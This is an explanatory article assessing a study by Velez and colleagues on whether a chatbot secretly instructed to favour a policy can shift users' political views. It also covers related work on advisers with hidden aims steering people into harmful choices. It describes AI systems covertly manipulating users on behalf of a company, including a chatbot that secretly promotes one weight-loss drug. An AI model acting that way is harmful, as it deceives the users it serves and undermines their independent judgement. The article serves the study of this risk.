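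Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracy. Their evidence is strong for the case where a company secretly tells its chatbot to favour one policy. The effect was tiny even though they chose a subject that should have been easy to raise, paid people to keep chatting and added features to create more chances to raise it.

The test covered only one issue, but other political issues would probably have given the chatbot even fewer chances to persuade. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. A company could create more chances by slanting answers on many subjects towards the left or the right, but outsiders would also have more chances to detect the slant by asking the chatbot the same questions over time.

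Eight weeks is also short compared with the years someone may spend with an assistant. The weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect, which is some evidence against a slow build-up. However, the instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not use post-training to make the models more persuasive. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive content. A company determined to persuade its loyal users could perhaps have a larger effect.

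Tiny effects can matter if they reach enough people. If the one-point shift on the imaginary ballot were real, a chatbot with ten million voters among its users would change about 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. But the confidence interval ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true shift could be zero or several times larger. The ballot also concerned an obscure issue, and people's choice of president is probably harder to change.

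The experiment is less informative about people who bring up politics themselves. The covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to raise the subject, whereas someone who asks a chatbot how to vote has already raised it and may welcome a long answer. Such requests are rare. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of conversations with Claude in the United States during the last week of September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Those who ask may also follow politics closely, which tends to make people harder to persuade, but that may not apply to someone who hasn't heard of half the candidates for a local office.

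Politics is also harder than most subjects for a chatbot to bring up unprompted. People regularly ask for advice about what to buy, how to treat an illness or whether to forgive a friend. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, an adviser with a hidden aim moved many people towards harmful choices on imaginary questions of this kind. A chatbot that secretly favours one weight-loss drug can recommend it when users ask about losing weight, without having to steer the conversation there.
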